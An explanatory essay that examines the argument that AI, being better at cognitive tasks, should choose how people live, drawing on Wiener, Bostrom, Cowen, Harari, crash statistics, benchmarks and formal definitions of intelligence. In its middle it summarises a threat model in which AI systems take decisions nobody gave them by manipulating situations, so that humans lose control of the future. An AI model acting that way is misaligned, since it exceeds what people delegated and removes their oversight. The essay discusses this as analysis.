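# If AI Is Better Than Humans at Every Cognitive Task, Is It Better at Choosing How to Live?

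## What does the argument say, and who has made it?

Artificial intelligence (AI) refers to computer systems that do work people otherwise do by thinking, such as playing chess, steering a car, reading a medical scan or answering questions in ordinary language. These systems already beat people at some of this work. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue defeated the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, and in 2013 The American Interest reported that an average chess program on almost any home computer would outplay any human.

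One argument extends this record to the largest decisions in a person's life. The argument is that AI will keep improving until it is better than people at everything that takes thought, that deciding how to live takes thought, and that AI will therefore be better at that too, so people should leave it to AI. Versions of the argument go back to the late 1940s. The writers who have put it forward mostly stop short of the last step, and some of the clearest statements come from people who meant them as a warning, so it helps to lay out the steps before asking who believes which.

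### The steps

- Premise 1 (the record): AI systems already outperform humans at many specific cognitive tasks, including some once thought to need human judgement.
- Premise 2 (generalisation): The record will extend until AI outperforms humans at every cognitive task.
- Premise 3 (the task premise): Choosing how to live is a cognitive task like the others, with results that can be better or worse whoever produces them.
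- Intermediate conclusion, from Premises 2 and 3: AI will be better than humans at choosing how to live.
- Premise 4 (deference): If something else is better than you at a task that matters to you, you should let it do the task.
- Final conclusion: People should let AI choose how they live.

Premise 1 is evidence for Premise 2 but not part of the deduction, and someone could accept Premise 2 on quite different grounds. If "task" means the same thing throughout, Premises 2 and 3 entail the intermediate conclusion, and together with Premise 4, they entail the final one.

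That proviso matters. In a loose sense a cognitive task is anything a person does by thinking, and choosing how to live obviously qualifies. In the stricter sense a task is a problem with inputs, possible outputs and a standard of success fixed before anyone attempts it. Chess fits exactly: the input is the position on the board, the outputs are the legal moves, and both players knew what checkmate was before they sat down. It is because chess has such a standard that anyone can say the computer is better at it. Premise 3 puts choosing how to live in the same class. (The idea that living well is a skill is an old one; Plato compared it to a craft.)

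A hypothetical case helps to distinguish the steps in the argument. Ana is 31 and must choose between a nursing job near her ageing parents and a research post abroad.

Some of what Ana is weighing, such as the salary, is a means to something else. Some of it may be an end, something she pursues for its own sake, such as time with her parents or discovering something nobody knew before. Her deliberation is her reasoning about what to do, and it ends in a decision, not only a belief. She could correctly conclude that the research post is the better career move without having decided whether to take it.

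Suppose Ana describes her situation to an AI system, which recommends going abroad and gives its reasons. If she reads the reasons and finds them convincing, she has changed her mind in the ordinary way. Deference means adopting another's judgement because it is theirs, without being persuaded by the reasons for it. Ana defers if she finds the reasons unconvincing, or never reads them, but goes abroad anyway because the system is usually right.

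### Adviser, or decider?

How much of the argument someone has to accept depends on what they would have AI do.

As an adviser, AI might tell Ana what rents are like abroad, what help her parents will probably need in five years, and perhaps which job it would recommend, but she would still decide. The system has to be good at some parts of the choice, but it need not be better than Ana at the whole, just as a friend with worse judgement than hers may still know the visa rules. It can therefore advise her even if Premise 2 is false and Premise 3 is mostly false, so long as some questions inside the choice have better and worse answers. Premise 4 is not needed, because she does not hand over any of the decision.

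The conclusion that AI should decide Ana's life, picking her job while she goes along with it, requires the whole argument. Strictly, AI wouldn't have to be better at "every cognitive task", only at choosing between lives. But then the evidence would have to come from choices between lives, and AI's wins at chess would no longer be relevant. The conclusion also requires Premise 4, where people tend to skip steps. Giving Ana good advice doesn't show that AI would choose better than she would, and even if it would, that alone doesn't mean she should let it.

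In a third arrangement, AI decides for a society: how many nurses Ana's region employs, which research gets money, and which taxes pay for both. The argument uses the same premises, but two of them have to cover more. Premise 3 now requires a standard of success for people who want different things from one another. Premise 4, as worded, is about handing over your own task, but a majority that hands public decisions to a machine also does so for the minority that voted against it. However, citizens already leave most public decisions to somebody else, so handing them to AI is less strange than it would be in Ana's own life, and large populations are in some ways more predictable than one person. Of the versions described here, this one appeared in print first.

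### Dubarle's governing machine and Wiener's reply

Dominique Dubarle, a Dominican friar trained in mathematical logic, reviewed *Cybernetics* in the French newspaper *Le Monde* on 28 December 1948. In that book Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, founded a science of control and communication in animals and machines. *Règne machinal* (2021), a pamphlet by the French technology critics Pièces et main d'œuvre, reprints the original text of the review.

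Dubarle asked whether a machine could run a state. He argued that a machine could forecast human behaviour in terms of probabilities, because devices that aim anti-aircraft guns already predicted where a pilot would probably fly next. A machine could also find the most favourable decision, within certain limits, and he wrote that the possibility of a chess-playing machine "suffices to establish it" (*suffit à l'établir*). He compared public affairs to games as the mathematician John von Neumann defined them, with players, moves and payoffs, although in public affairs the rules are incomplete and there are many players. He combined these ideas into a *machine à gouverner*, a governing machine, which would make the state the best-informed player in every game and leave everyone else to choose between ruin and co-operation.

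When Dubarle made this argument, the chess machine was still a plan. He wrote only that one could conceive of a machine that would beat any player of average strength. He therefore made the leap from chess to government before the victories that now support it.

Dubarle did not advocate such a machine, though. Triclot's (2010) study of the article, *La machine à gouverner*, calls it a dystopia in the subtitle. After describing the machine, Dubarle raised a difficulty that still applies: in human affairs the rules change during the game, partly because the players react to the results. The Gallup polls had just got the 1948 American presidential election wrong. As far as he could judge, prediction would be stable only if most people either stayed ignorant of what the skilled players were doing or had enough good will to leave their decisions to a privileged few. This reverses Premise 4, because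 the machine may be better only once people have agreed to defer, whereas the argument above has them defer because it is better.

Wiener answered him in a popular book, *The Human Use of Human Beings* (1954), which quotes the article at length. His English version says the chess machine is "considered to establish" the point, which is weaker than the French. Wiener said the governing machine did not frighten him as a machine, because it was far too crude to take over. He feared the people who might use it to control everyone else, and political leaders who might govern as if by machine even without one.

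Wiener's more lasting point distinguishes "know-how", the skill of accomplishing purposes, from "know-what", by which people determine what their purposes are to be. In this report's terms, know-what concerns ends. His example is an American engineer who bought an expensive player-piano but was interested only in the mechanism, not the music. Wiener was willing to believe that a machine could soon play chess at a high amateur level or better, but he denied that anyone could learn what to want from more skill of this sort.

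He then divided decision-making machines into two kinds. A machine that cannot learn is literal-minded, like the talisman in W. W. Jacobs's tale *The Monkey's Paw*, which grants a father's wish for a sum of money, which arrives as compensation for his son's death at the factory. A machine that can learn is more like the genie in the bottle, because nothing obliges it to decide as its owners would have decided, or in a way they could accept. Wiener wrote of the literal kind, "Woe to us if we let it decide our conduct", but he allowed an exception where people have examined the laws of the machine's action beforehand and know that it will act on principles acceptable to them. He thus replaced Premise 4 with a stricter rule, under which being better at the task is not enough to justify handing over a decision. He added that whoever hands over a choice of good and evil stays responsible for it.

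### From better thinking to better living

Dubarle and Wiener were writing about government and war. In 2003 the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the inference a more general form in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. He defines a superintelligence as an intellect that vastly outperforms the best human brains in practically every field, including general wisdom. He does not infer this general superiority from wins at particular tasks, and he points out that Deep Blue was smart in only one narrow domain. By his definition, something very close to Premise 2 is true of any superintelligence, and the open question is whether anyone will build one.

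He next states Premise 3 with a condition. "To the extent that ethics is a cognitive pursuit", a superintelligence would do it better than human thinkers. It would give more accurate answers to ethical questions that have correct answers reachable by reasoning and evidence. People could therefore delegate many investigations and decisions to it. If they did not know how to rate an outcome, they could ask the machine to estimate how they would have rated it after thinking for a very long time with better memories and more intelligence. Ana might ask about her two jobs this way.

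The condition matters, since Bostrom does not claim to know how far ethics is a cognitive pursuit. He also holds that being able to delegate decisions to the machine does not excuse anyone from taking care over its top-level goal, which its designers have to choose and on which the entire human future may depend. On his account, then, people have to make at least one very large decision about ends before they can hand over the rest.

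The economist Tyler Cowen, who at 15 became New Jersey's youngest chess champion up to that time, based much of his book *Average Is Over* (2013) on freestyle chess, in which people may consult computer programs during play. At the time, a practised human with a computer could usually beat a computer alone. But the best human players did not make the best partners, because they overruled the computer too often. Good freestyle players ran two or three programs and concentrated on the positions where the programs disagreed. In a passage quoted in Farnam Street's summary of the book, Cowen says that the chess program Shredder's judgement is in most situations "simply better than my own", and that he must "defer accordingly". He also lists exceptions, including complex strategic positions and some endgames.

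Cowen expected the same pattern in medicine and then in love. The good doctor of the future, he thought, would be modest enough to let the machine's diagnosis stand. On love, he told McBain (2013), in *Why the future will be unfair*, that many of his single friends hold "quite arbitrary standards", that programs would nudge people out of them, and that those willing to be nudged "will on average marry better". He had met his own wife on the dating site Match.com. She is a liberal and he is a libertarian, and he admitted that she might have been less keen to meet him had she known his politics. The Daily Beast quotes a more elaborate forecast from the book, a pocket device that reads a woman's pulse and breathing during a date and reports how much she likes the man.

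Cowen's position lies somewhere between treating AI as an adviser and treating it as the decider. The human still makes the moves but learns to defer mostly to the program. This is persuasive for chess, because Cowen wants to win, Shredder is designed to win, and the result shows which of them was right. It is less convincing for marriage. A chess program helps a player achieve a goal he already has, but the dating program in Cowen's account gets people to drop some of their standards. He could answer that a rule like "no libertarians" was only ever a means to a happy marriage, and a bad one, so the program changes the means without changing the goal. That must be true of some rules, but others are part of what the person wants, and freestyle chess doesn't help us tell which are which.

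Reviewers quickly noticed the gap. Kirkus Reviews noted that Cowen was extrapolating from a "highly regularized environment", and Publishers Weekly's review, *Average Is Over* (2013), complained that he spent chapter after chapter on computer chess instead of giving evidence that anyone's life would become better. Cowen himself offers evidence that weakens the argument. He reports that by the summer of 2011, more than half of the emails sent on Match.com came from matches the site had recommended, and he takes this to show that people will defer to machines even when the machines "aren't necessarily better at the task at hand". If so, the popularity of an AI adviser is poor evidence of its quality. Cowen also had some misgivings about the future he predicted. Nextgov's *Get Ready For Data-Driven Romance* (2013) excerpts a conversation in which he says "there's something oppressive about it",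 because machines would record every mistake.

### The argument as a forecast

The historian Yuval Noah Harari has probably put the argument before more readers than anyone else here. He predicts that people will give authority to algorithms and warns against it, though people sometimes take him for a supporter. In the Nautilus interview *Yuval Noah Harari Is Worried About Our Souls*, he says that traffic accidents kill more than a million people a year and that human error causes almost all of them. He expects that computers at the wheel would prevent perhaps 90 per cent, so he thinks letting them drive is a very good idea. He says giving authority to algorithms becomes a bad idea when they get to decide what people study, where they live, whom they marry and whom they vote for.

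His argument does not depend on doubting the machines' ability. He says their recommendations need only be better on average than people's own choices, and people often choose terribly. Someone follows a recommendation, finds that it worked, follows the next, and over a few years gradually loses the skill of deciding without one, as drivers who rely on Google Maps lose their sense of the city. They still have the authority to say no in theory, but in practice it has moved to the algorithm. This complicates the distinction between an adviser and a decider, because Ana could go from having one to having the other without ever choosing to.

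In another interview, Noema's *Human History ‘Will End When Men Become Gods’*, Harari calls the outlook "dataism" and says that authority once came from God, then from people's own feelings, and is now passing to whoever holds the data and can analyse it. He is more guarded here. He says that with enough data the algorithms can "allegedly" make much better decisions, that there is a good chance their authority will turn out to be a myth, and that he is not calling dataism good. The interviews leave it unclear whether Harari accepts the intermediate conclusion or only expects other people to. His forecast doesn't depend on whether he accepts it, because people hand over authority based on what they believe about the machine.

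AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, makes the argument without a "should". Its 2024 wiki entry, *Argument for AI x-risk from loss of control through inferiority* ("x-risk" is short for existential risk, a threat to humanity's survival or its whole future), also starts with cars. Human control of a car may soon be rare and a disadvantage, and the same may happen wherever people use judgement. The entry then sets out five steps. First, AI systems become much more competent than humans at making decisions. Second, people therefore give them most decisions wherever competence matters. Third, the systems also take some decisions that nobody gave them, because their skill lets them manipulate situations. Fourth, humans lose control of the future. Fifth, a future outside human control will be bad by human values.

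The AI Impacts argument begins almost the same way as the argument about how to live, but it ends in catastrophe because of two differences. First, AI Impacts predicts that people will hand over a task to whatever does it better, while Premise 4 says that they should. Second, "competent" in the AI Impacts version means something closer to Wiener's know-how, which a system could have in abundance while pursuing ends that nobody would endorse. Premise 3 instead treats a better chooser as one whose choices turn out better for the person. AI Impacts adds that the argument may also work if the systems are merely cheaper or faster, so people might hand over decisions to systems that decide no better than they do. It also lists the counterargument that owning far superior software does not generally seem to disempower people, even when the software makes many "decisions" in carrying out their will.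 That is a fair description of a spreadsheet or a chess program, but it less obviously describes a system that tells its owner which job to take.

By 2025 some people were reportedly using AI in roughly that way. In May of that year Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, spoke at an investors' event about how different age groups use ChatGPT, the company's conversational AI system. *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says Gen Z and millennials are using ChatGPT* (Lake, 2026) reports him saying that older people use it as a replacement for Google, people in their twenties and thirties use it as something like a life adviser, and college students use it as an operating system, though he called this a gross oversimplification. He added that the college students "don't really make life decisions without asking ChatGPT what they should do". Altman was giving his impressions of people who use a product his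 company sells, not survey results.

Two months later, at a Federal Reserve conference in Washington on 22 July, Altman sounded less pleased. TechRadar's *Sam Altman says there’s ‘Something about collectively deciding’* reports that he described young people who tell ChatGPT everything going on in their lives and plan to do whatever it says, which he said "feels really bad to me". He also said that even if ChatGPT gave much better advice than any human therapist, something about collectively deciding to live as the AI directs "feels bad and dangerous". Gross (2025) gives the full sentence in *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says AI has life-altering potential*.

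With "even if", Altman grants, for the sake of argument, most of what the intermediate conclusion claims, but he is still reluctant to accept the final one, so he objects to Premise 4. He showed the same reluctance about medicine. PC Gamer reports that on the same occasion he called ChatGPT a better diagnostician than most doctors in the world, most of the time, but said he really did want a human doctor. A diagnosis is right or wrong in a way that a choice of career may not be, which suggests that his unease does not come only from doubts about whether a life can be scored.

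He gave little reason. Gross reports his fear that people will come to depend on such systems without noticing and that society could then "veer in a sort of strange direction" without anyone intending harm. That concern is about millions of people taking the same advice, and it could be sound even if the advice were good for each of them. Ana, who is choosing between two jobs, gets no clear guidance from this worry.

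## What do chess, driving and other wins tell us about the next task?

Premise 2 predicts that AI will keep winning until it beats people at every cognitive task. How much the existing wins support that prediction depends on what AI won at, so we need to know what people counted as success in each case and who chose that standard.

### Chess

Chess is the cleanest case. Players measure strength with Elo ratings, which they calculate from results so that the gap between two ratings predicts the score between two players. If the stronger player leads by $d$ points, their expected score per game, with a draw worth half a point, is

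$$E = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-d/400}}$$

Magnus Carlsen reached the highest chess rating of any human, 2882, in 2014. Stockfish, a free chess program, is rated roughly 3,600 on lists that rank programs. With a gap of about 700 points, Carlsen at his peak would be expected to score fewer than two points in a hundred games against Stockfish. This estimate is rough because programs get their ratings mostly by playing other programs, so the two scales aren't exactly comparable, but nobody disputes that Stockfish would win.

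The freestyle chess players Cowen described in 2013 could still improve on the machine's play, but there is much less room for that now. Correspondence chess, where players have days to think about each move and may consult programs, is the closest thing to a continuing test. Top games now end overwhelmingly in draws, so whatever the human adds rarely changes the result. A person can still choose which lines the program should examine for longer, but someone who overrules its moves is far more likely to make them worse than better.

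The rules of chess define what counts as winning, so programmers don't have to. AlphaZero, which the AI company DeepMind presented in 2017, started with only those rules and learned by playing against itself. It used the results of finished games to adjust itself to favour the kinds of moves that led to wins. An engineer who wants to train a system this way for another task first has to find a way to judge success at that task.

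### Driving

Unlike chess, driving has no clear definition of winning. A trip can be quick, smooth or considerate to other road users, and there is no agreed way to combine these into one score. Researchers mostly count crashes per mile instead, and even that requires many judgment calls.

The most useful independent comparison comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body that car insurers fund. In the preprint *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) studied Waymo's driverless taxis. American regulators required companies to report even trivial incidents involving automated vehicles, such as a scraped undercarriage, whereas human drivers leave about half of their crashes unreported. To make the records comparable, the researchers read the companies' accounts and asked whether a reasonable person would have reported each incident to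 the police. They answered yes or maybe for only 22 per cent of 736 incidents.

Of these, 64 involved Waymo cars with no human driver. The cars covered about 50 million miles in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin between 2021 and 2024, which makes 1.28 crashes per million miles. Human drivers in the same urban areas had 4.06, so Waymo's rate was 68 per cent lower, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 60 to 75 per cent.

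Waymo's advantage over human drivers was uneven. Its cars ran into the back of another vehicle 91 per cent less often than human drivers did, but were hit from behind only 40 per cent less often, and the interval for that figure just includes no difference. The smaller reduction makes sense because a car has limited control over the driver behind it. Waymo's overall crash rate was 76 per cent lower than the human rate in Phoenix and 35 per cent lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was slightly higher, but that figure is based on two crashes. Waymo had no fatal crashes, but at the human rate only about one would be expected in 50 million miles.

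Waymo's own comparison covers many more miles. Its regularly updated *Safety Impact* page covers 271.3 million driverless miles in five cities through June 2026, and reports 82 per cent fewer injury crashes and 95 per cent fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths than its human benchmark. At intersections, the company counted 15 injury crashes, compared with 404 expected from the benchmark. The method has been peer-reviewed, in an earlier round covering 56.7 million miles that Waymo's researchers published in the journal *Traffic Injury Prevention* in 2025.

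| | Teoh and colleagues | Waymo |
|---|---|---|
| Driverless miles | 50 million | 271.3 million |
| Waymo injury crashes per million miles | 0.28 | 0.67 |
| Human injury crashes per million miles | 1.49 | 3.77 |
| Difference | 81% lower | 82% lower |
| Human rate in San Francisco | 1.27 | 6.71 |

The two reductions are almost the same, but the human baselines differ widely. Waymo raises the human figure to allow for the 32 per cent of injury crashes that are not reported to the police, and it gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most. Teoh and colleagues make neither adjustment, and their San Francisco area includes Oakland and other places outside Waymo's territory. Waymo also counts any alleged injury in its own crashes, however minor the crash, which helps to explain why its cars' rate is higher than in the IIHS figures. Each choice is defensible, but researchers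 had to decide which human drivers to compare the cars with, and a chess match requires no such decision.

Both baselines also include people who were drunk, tired or looking at their phones. Teoh and colleagues say that this compares the cars with how people drive on average, not with how well a person could drive. Waymo says the mileage figures needed to calculate a crash rate for sober, attentive drivers are not readily available. Insurance claims give a partial answer. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises an analysis of 25.3 million Waymo miles. Bodily-injury claims were 92 per cent lower than for drivers overall and 90 per cent lower than for drivers of the newest cars, which have modern driver assistance, so better cars explain little of the gap.

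Driverless cars' crashes injure fewer people partly because the cars are often empty. Nobody was inside about half of the Waymo cars in the IIHS crashes. In *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, a preprint on automated driving systems from several companies, Jang (2026) compared the share of crashes involving driverless and human-driven cars in which someone was injured, and attributed about 42 per cent of the gap to empty vehicles. Empty seats do not explain driverless cars' lower crash rate.

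Both comparisons also exclude freeways and cover only cities that get no appreciable snow. Waymo's cars can get help from remote staff, and when they carry passengers, the passengers choose the destination. Waymo's competitors don't publish comparable mileage, so their crash rates are unknown. In IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the institute's president, David Harkey, says the cars are safer than human drivers "on a limited scale". That seems right. Premise 1 holds for driving if it means that one company's cars crash much less often than people on the ordinary streets of a few American cities.

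### Formulas against experts

Someone could accept all of this and still object that chess and driving don't require the kind of judgement that a doctor or a wise friend has. The best evidence against this objection predates driverless cars, and most of it doesn't involve AI in the modern sense.

In 1954 Paul Meehl, a psychologist at the University of Minnesota, published *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*, which compared two ways of using the same information about a person. Suppose a hospital has a patient's test results, life history and interview ratings. A clinician can read the file and predict whether the patient will relapse, perhaps after discussing it with colleagues. Or a formula can combine the same facts, giving each a fixed weight. Researchers later check which method's predictions were right more often.

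Decades of such contests followed. In *Comparative efficiency of informal (subjective, impressionistic) and formal (mechanical, algorithmic) prediction procedures*, Grove and Meehl reviewed 136 studies on a wide range of outcomes and concluded that the formula was "almost invariably equal to or superior" to the expert. The 2000 meta-analysis *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, by Grove, Zald and colleagues, found that formulas were about 10 per cent more accurate on average. Formulas did substantially better in 33 to 47 per cent of the studies, depending on the method of analysis, and experts did substantially better in 6 to 16 per cent. In the rest, roughly half, neither had much of an advantage.

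The formula typically ties with the expert or wins by a modest margin. Even a tie favors the formula, because it costs almost nothing to run and gives consistent answers. Clinicians believed that formulas couldn't match their predictions, which they thought called for experience and a feel for the individual case, and on the whole they were wrong. Their mistake weakens the same argument when people make it about choosing how to live.

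Two things limit how far this evidence supports the argument. The experts lost at combining information, which is only part of their work. They often had to gather it first, and an interviewer's impression could be one of the formula's inputs. More importantly, the researchers had picked an outcome that would either happen or not. A formula built from past researchers' careers might estimate Ana's chance of getting a permanent post abroad better than her professor could, though predictions about individual lives have limits. But someone would first have to choose a permanent post as the outcome to predict, and that is only one of the things she is weighing.

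### Can one count the wins?

The simplest argument from Premise 1 to Premise 2 extrapolates from past wins. Machines have beaten people at one task after another, and people who said a particular task was safe have usually had to take it back, so machines will probably win at the remaining tasks too.

The list of AI wins has a selection problem, because a win is recorded only if someone can tell that it happened. Chess, driving safety and relapse prediction are on the list because performance at each can be scored. If some tasks can't be scored, machines can neither win nor lose at them, and those tasks will never appear on the list. Someone who looks only at the list would see only wins and might conclude that no such tasks exist.

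Another objection is that "AI" refers to many different things. Stockfish cannot steer a car, Waymo's software cannot play chess, and Meehl's formulas could do neither. These wins look more like the history of machinery than the progress of one increasingly capable system. Cranes lift more than people and trains outrun them, but nobody infers that some machine must be better than a person at every physical activity, including dancing.

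The strength of this objection depends on which of two claims Premise 2 makes. It could mean that for every task there will be some system that beats people at it, or that a single system will beat people at every task. The objection is strong against inferring the second claim from past wins. It is weaker against the first, because engineers with a score, enough data and enough money have repeatedly built systems that beat people, and it's reasonable to expect them to do so again. The argument about how to live could rely on the first claim, but only if the engineers' usual method, which starts with a score, also works for choosing a life.

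### One model, many tests

The more ambitious argument assumes that a common ability lies behind performance on different tasks. People who do well at one mental test tend to do well at others. If the same is true of AI models because they have a general capacity to reason and learn, then a win at one task is evidence of how they will do at tasks nobody has tried them on yet. This argument also answers the objection that the wins came from many different machines, because single general models now do much of what used to need separate ones.

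Scores on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark (standard set of test problems) from the ARC Prize Foundation, show how fast AI has improved. The test puts the player in small game-like environments without instructions, so the player has to work out both the rules and the goal. People can solve all of them. When the foundation released the test in March 2026, the best of the leading models scored 0.5 per cent. The foundation later reported scores of 30.16 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 in July and 62.7 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. It measured Astra's score using the software set-up it uses to compare models like for like. With memory-handling features designed by OpenAI, the same model reached 99.9 per cent.

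FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of research-level mathematics problems from Epoch AI, an institute that tracks AI progress. The best score was about 5 per cent when the set launched in July 2025. *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*, an article from the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI, reports that in September 2026 GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent on a corrected version and Epoch declared the tier saturated, meaning that the problems are now too easy to show which of the best models is better. Anyone who cited Tier 4 or ARC-AGI-3 as proof of what AI cannot do would have had to retract the claim within about fourteen months for Tier 4 and within six for ARC-AGI-3.

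Driving is an example of the same mistake. North Dakota University System's *A Duty to Use Autonomous Vehicles?*, an essay apparently from 2023, describes driverless cars as far too unreliable to be safer than ordinary driving. In figures from Teoh and colleagues, Waymo's crash rate that year was already less than half the human rate. The essay also argues that driving takes imagination and empathy, and cites a British survey in which 91 per cent of respondents said that being considerate to other road users is as important as following the formal rules. Crash counts can't refute that argument because they don't measure consideration, but they do show that a car can avoid most crashes without the human qualities the essay thinks machines lack.

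GPT-6 Astra's scores on two such different tests are decent evidence that something carries over between tasks, but they don't establish what it is. Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks into a single Capabilities Index, which is informative only to the extent that models that are good at one benchmark tend to be good at the others. That correlation could arise without a common ability. A newer model has usually had more data, more computing power and more practice on the kinds of problems its developers test for. If developers improve every measured skill at once, the scores will rise together even if the skills have little to do with each other.

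The next benchmark score will probably go up whichever explanation is right. But the explanation matters a lot for a task that nobody can measure. A real common ability might carry over to that task, while broad practice on measurable problems might not, and we couldn't use a benchmark to tell which explanation is right there.

### What happens when the test is of judgement?

The driving research includes a small experiment in judgement. The IIHS researchers had read crash reports themselves, but Jang gave the reports to Claude Sonnet 4.6, a general language model from Anthropic, with written guidance on when a reasonable person would call the police. On a similar set of incidents, Claude answered yes or maybe 26.8 per cent of the time, compared with 21.6 per cent for the human researchers, which is fairly close for a question with no exact answer.

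The detailed results are less reassuring. The model was right 99.6 per cent of the time on plain matters of fact, such as whether a crash happened on a public road, but it identified the type of crash correctly only 74.4 per cent of the time. When Jang made small edits to the reports that should have made no difference, such as changing the company's name, the model's answer on whether to call the police changed in about 18 per cent of cases. In 26 crashes the recorded damage showed that the automated car had hit the other vehicle, but the model reached that conclusion in only 7. Jang's explanation is that the model drifted towards the account given by the companies, which wrote the reports, even though its instructions were to go by the points of contact.

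This was one model doing one task, and a stronger model might do better. But it shows how uneven ability can be. The same system that read the facts almost perfectly was easily swayed on who did what to whom, a common question in ordinary life. If Ana described her choice in a way that already leaned towards going abroad, she would have some reason to wonder whether the system's advice leaned that way too.

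Jang could identify the mistakes about who hit whom because the regulator's files recorded where the cars had touched. For the question about the reasonable person there was no such record, only the opinion of three researchers and some rough checks, such as whether police had become involved. If the model had disagreed with the researchers because it understood reasonable people better than they did, the disagreement would have counted against it when its answers were compared with theirs.

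Tests of moral and practical judgement generally have this problem. People have to write the answer key, usually from what a panel of experts or a majority of respondents thought. If a model outscores the average person on such a test, it agrees with the panel more often than most people do. The test can't show that the model is wiser than the panel unless the answers are scored against something other than the panel's judgement. In mathematics, someone who distrusts the official answer can work through the problem again. This is how Epoch could publish corrections in June 2026, after finding errors in 42 per cent of the FrontierMath problems. It is much less clear how anyone would find a mistake in the official answer to Ana's problem.

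The philosopher Shannon Vallor would object at an earlier step. Vallor (2024), in *The Danger Of Superhuman AI Is Not What You Think*, describes asking the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio how a system without conscious self-reflection, empathy or moral intelligence becomes superhuman "merely by being a faster problem-solver". Her objection to the word "superhuman" is fair, but it doesn't defeat Premise 2, which says only that AI will get better results at cognitive tasks. Waymo's cars don't need to feel anything about pedestrians to hit fewer of them than human drivers do. But she may be right about what belongs on the list of tasks. If choosing how to live consists partly in reflecting on one's own life and caring how it goes, a system could outperform people on every existing test and still not have begun to choose how to live.

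The evidence for Premise 2 is strong for any task where people can say beforehand what success would look like and check for it afterwards. It would be unwise to bet on such a task staying out of reach for long, even if no system can do it today. These wins don't support Premise 3, because in every case somebody had settled what would count as doing well before the machine began. Premise 3 assumes that someone can do the same for Ana.

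## Is choosing how to live the kind of task that can be scored?

AI researchers have thought hard about where standards of success come from, because they want definitions that cover both a chess program and a driverless taxi. In the definitions they use most, the score comes from outside the system being evaluated.

### Where the reward comes from

In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) tried to write a definition of intelligence that would apply to any machine. They collected psychologists' definitions of human intelligence and extracted a common core, which is an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. An agent is anything that receives information and picks actions, such as a program or a person. An environment is whatever the agent deals with, such as a chess opponent.

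In each round, the agent receives an observation and a reward, then acts. The reward is a number between 0 and 1 that indicates how good the agent's current situation is, and the agent aims to collect as much reward as possible. Legg and Hutter took the idea from animal research. Researchers can't explain a test to a rat, so they give it food when it does the right thing. Rewards are useful for testing machines for the same reason, since many of them don't understand instructions.

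They then gave every agent a single score:

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_\mu^\pi$$

- $\pi$ is the agent, or strictly the rule by which it picks its next action from everything that has happened so far.
- $\mu$ is one environment, which is a rule for what the agent will observe, and what reward it will get, after each action.
- $E$ is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose rewards never add up to more than 1.
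- $V_\mu^\pi$ is the total reward that agent $\pi$ can expect to collect in environment $\mu$.
- $K(\mu)$ is the complexity of the environment, measured as the length in bits of the shortest program that reproduces it.
- $2^{-K(\mu)}$ is the weight that the environment gets in the total. Each extra bit halves it, so an environment that takes 10 bits to describe counts 1,024 times as much as one that takes 20.
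- $\Upsilon(\pi)$, the sum over all the environments, is the agent's universal intelligence.

Legg and Veness (2011) note in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* that this number is only asymptotically computable, which means a computer can get closer and closer to it but never calculate it exactly. The weights are also open to dispute. Legg and Hutter justify them with Occam's razor, the principle that one should prefer the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports the attempt to measure intelligence by how well an agent decides in many environments, but rejects Occam's razor as a reason for weighting the environments this way.

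$V$ is the part of the formula that matters most for Premise 3, because the environment supplies the reward and so, as Legg and Hutter put it, "implicitly" defines the goal. A high score therefore shows that an agent is good at getting whatever its environments reward, but it is no evidence about which rewards are worth having.

Suppose a programmer could simulate Ana's next forty years. The set $E$ would then contain one version that rewards her for time with her parents, another that rewards her for discoveries, and a huge number of others. An agent with a very high score might do well in nearly all of them once it had worked out which one it was in. But its intelligence would not determine which version correctly describes Ana's life.

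The same goes for time. Legg and Hutter compare an agent that quickly finds a way to get 0.9 in every round with one that explores for 80 rounds, averaging 0.2, and then gets 1.0 in every round. After 100 rounds the first has 90 points and the second has 36. Their totals are equal at round 640, and then the explorer is ahead. Ana's research post might also bring lean years first and better ones later, and whether it is worth it depends partly on how much the early years count.

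Researchers usually handle this by multiplying a reward by a discount rate $\gamma$ (gamma), a number between 0 and 1, once for every round of delay. At $\gamma = 0.95$, a reward of 0.7 is worth about 0.42 if it comes ten rounds later and almost nothing after a hundred. Legg and Hutter didn't want their definition to depend on a choice of $\gamma$. They considered a formula that makes an agent look ahead in proportion to its age, and remarked that people of age $k$ perhaps don't usually plan more than $k$ years ahead. They eventually capped the total reward at 1 instead, so the rewards already include a preference between sooner and later. This works well for a definition of intelligence, but whoever specifies the environment still has to decide how much later years count.

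### The best policy for what?

Engineers normally work with something smaller, a Markov decision process. It has a set of states the world can be in, a set of actions, the probability that each action in each state leads to each next state, and a reward function $R$, the rule that scores what happens. A policy is a rule that picks an action in every state, and the best policy is

$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi}\ \mathbf{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t R(s_t, a_t)\right]$$

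Here $s_t$ and $a_t$ are the state and action at step $t$, $\mathbf{E}$ is the expected value (the average over everything that might happen), and "arg max" means the policy with the highest expected value. Without $R$ there is nothing to maximise, so "the best policy" has no meaning.

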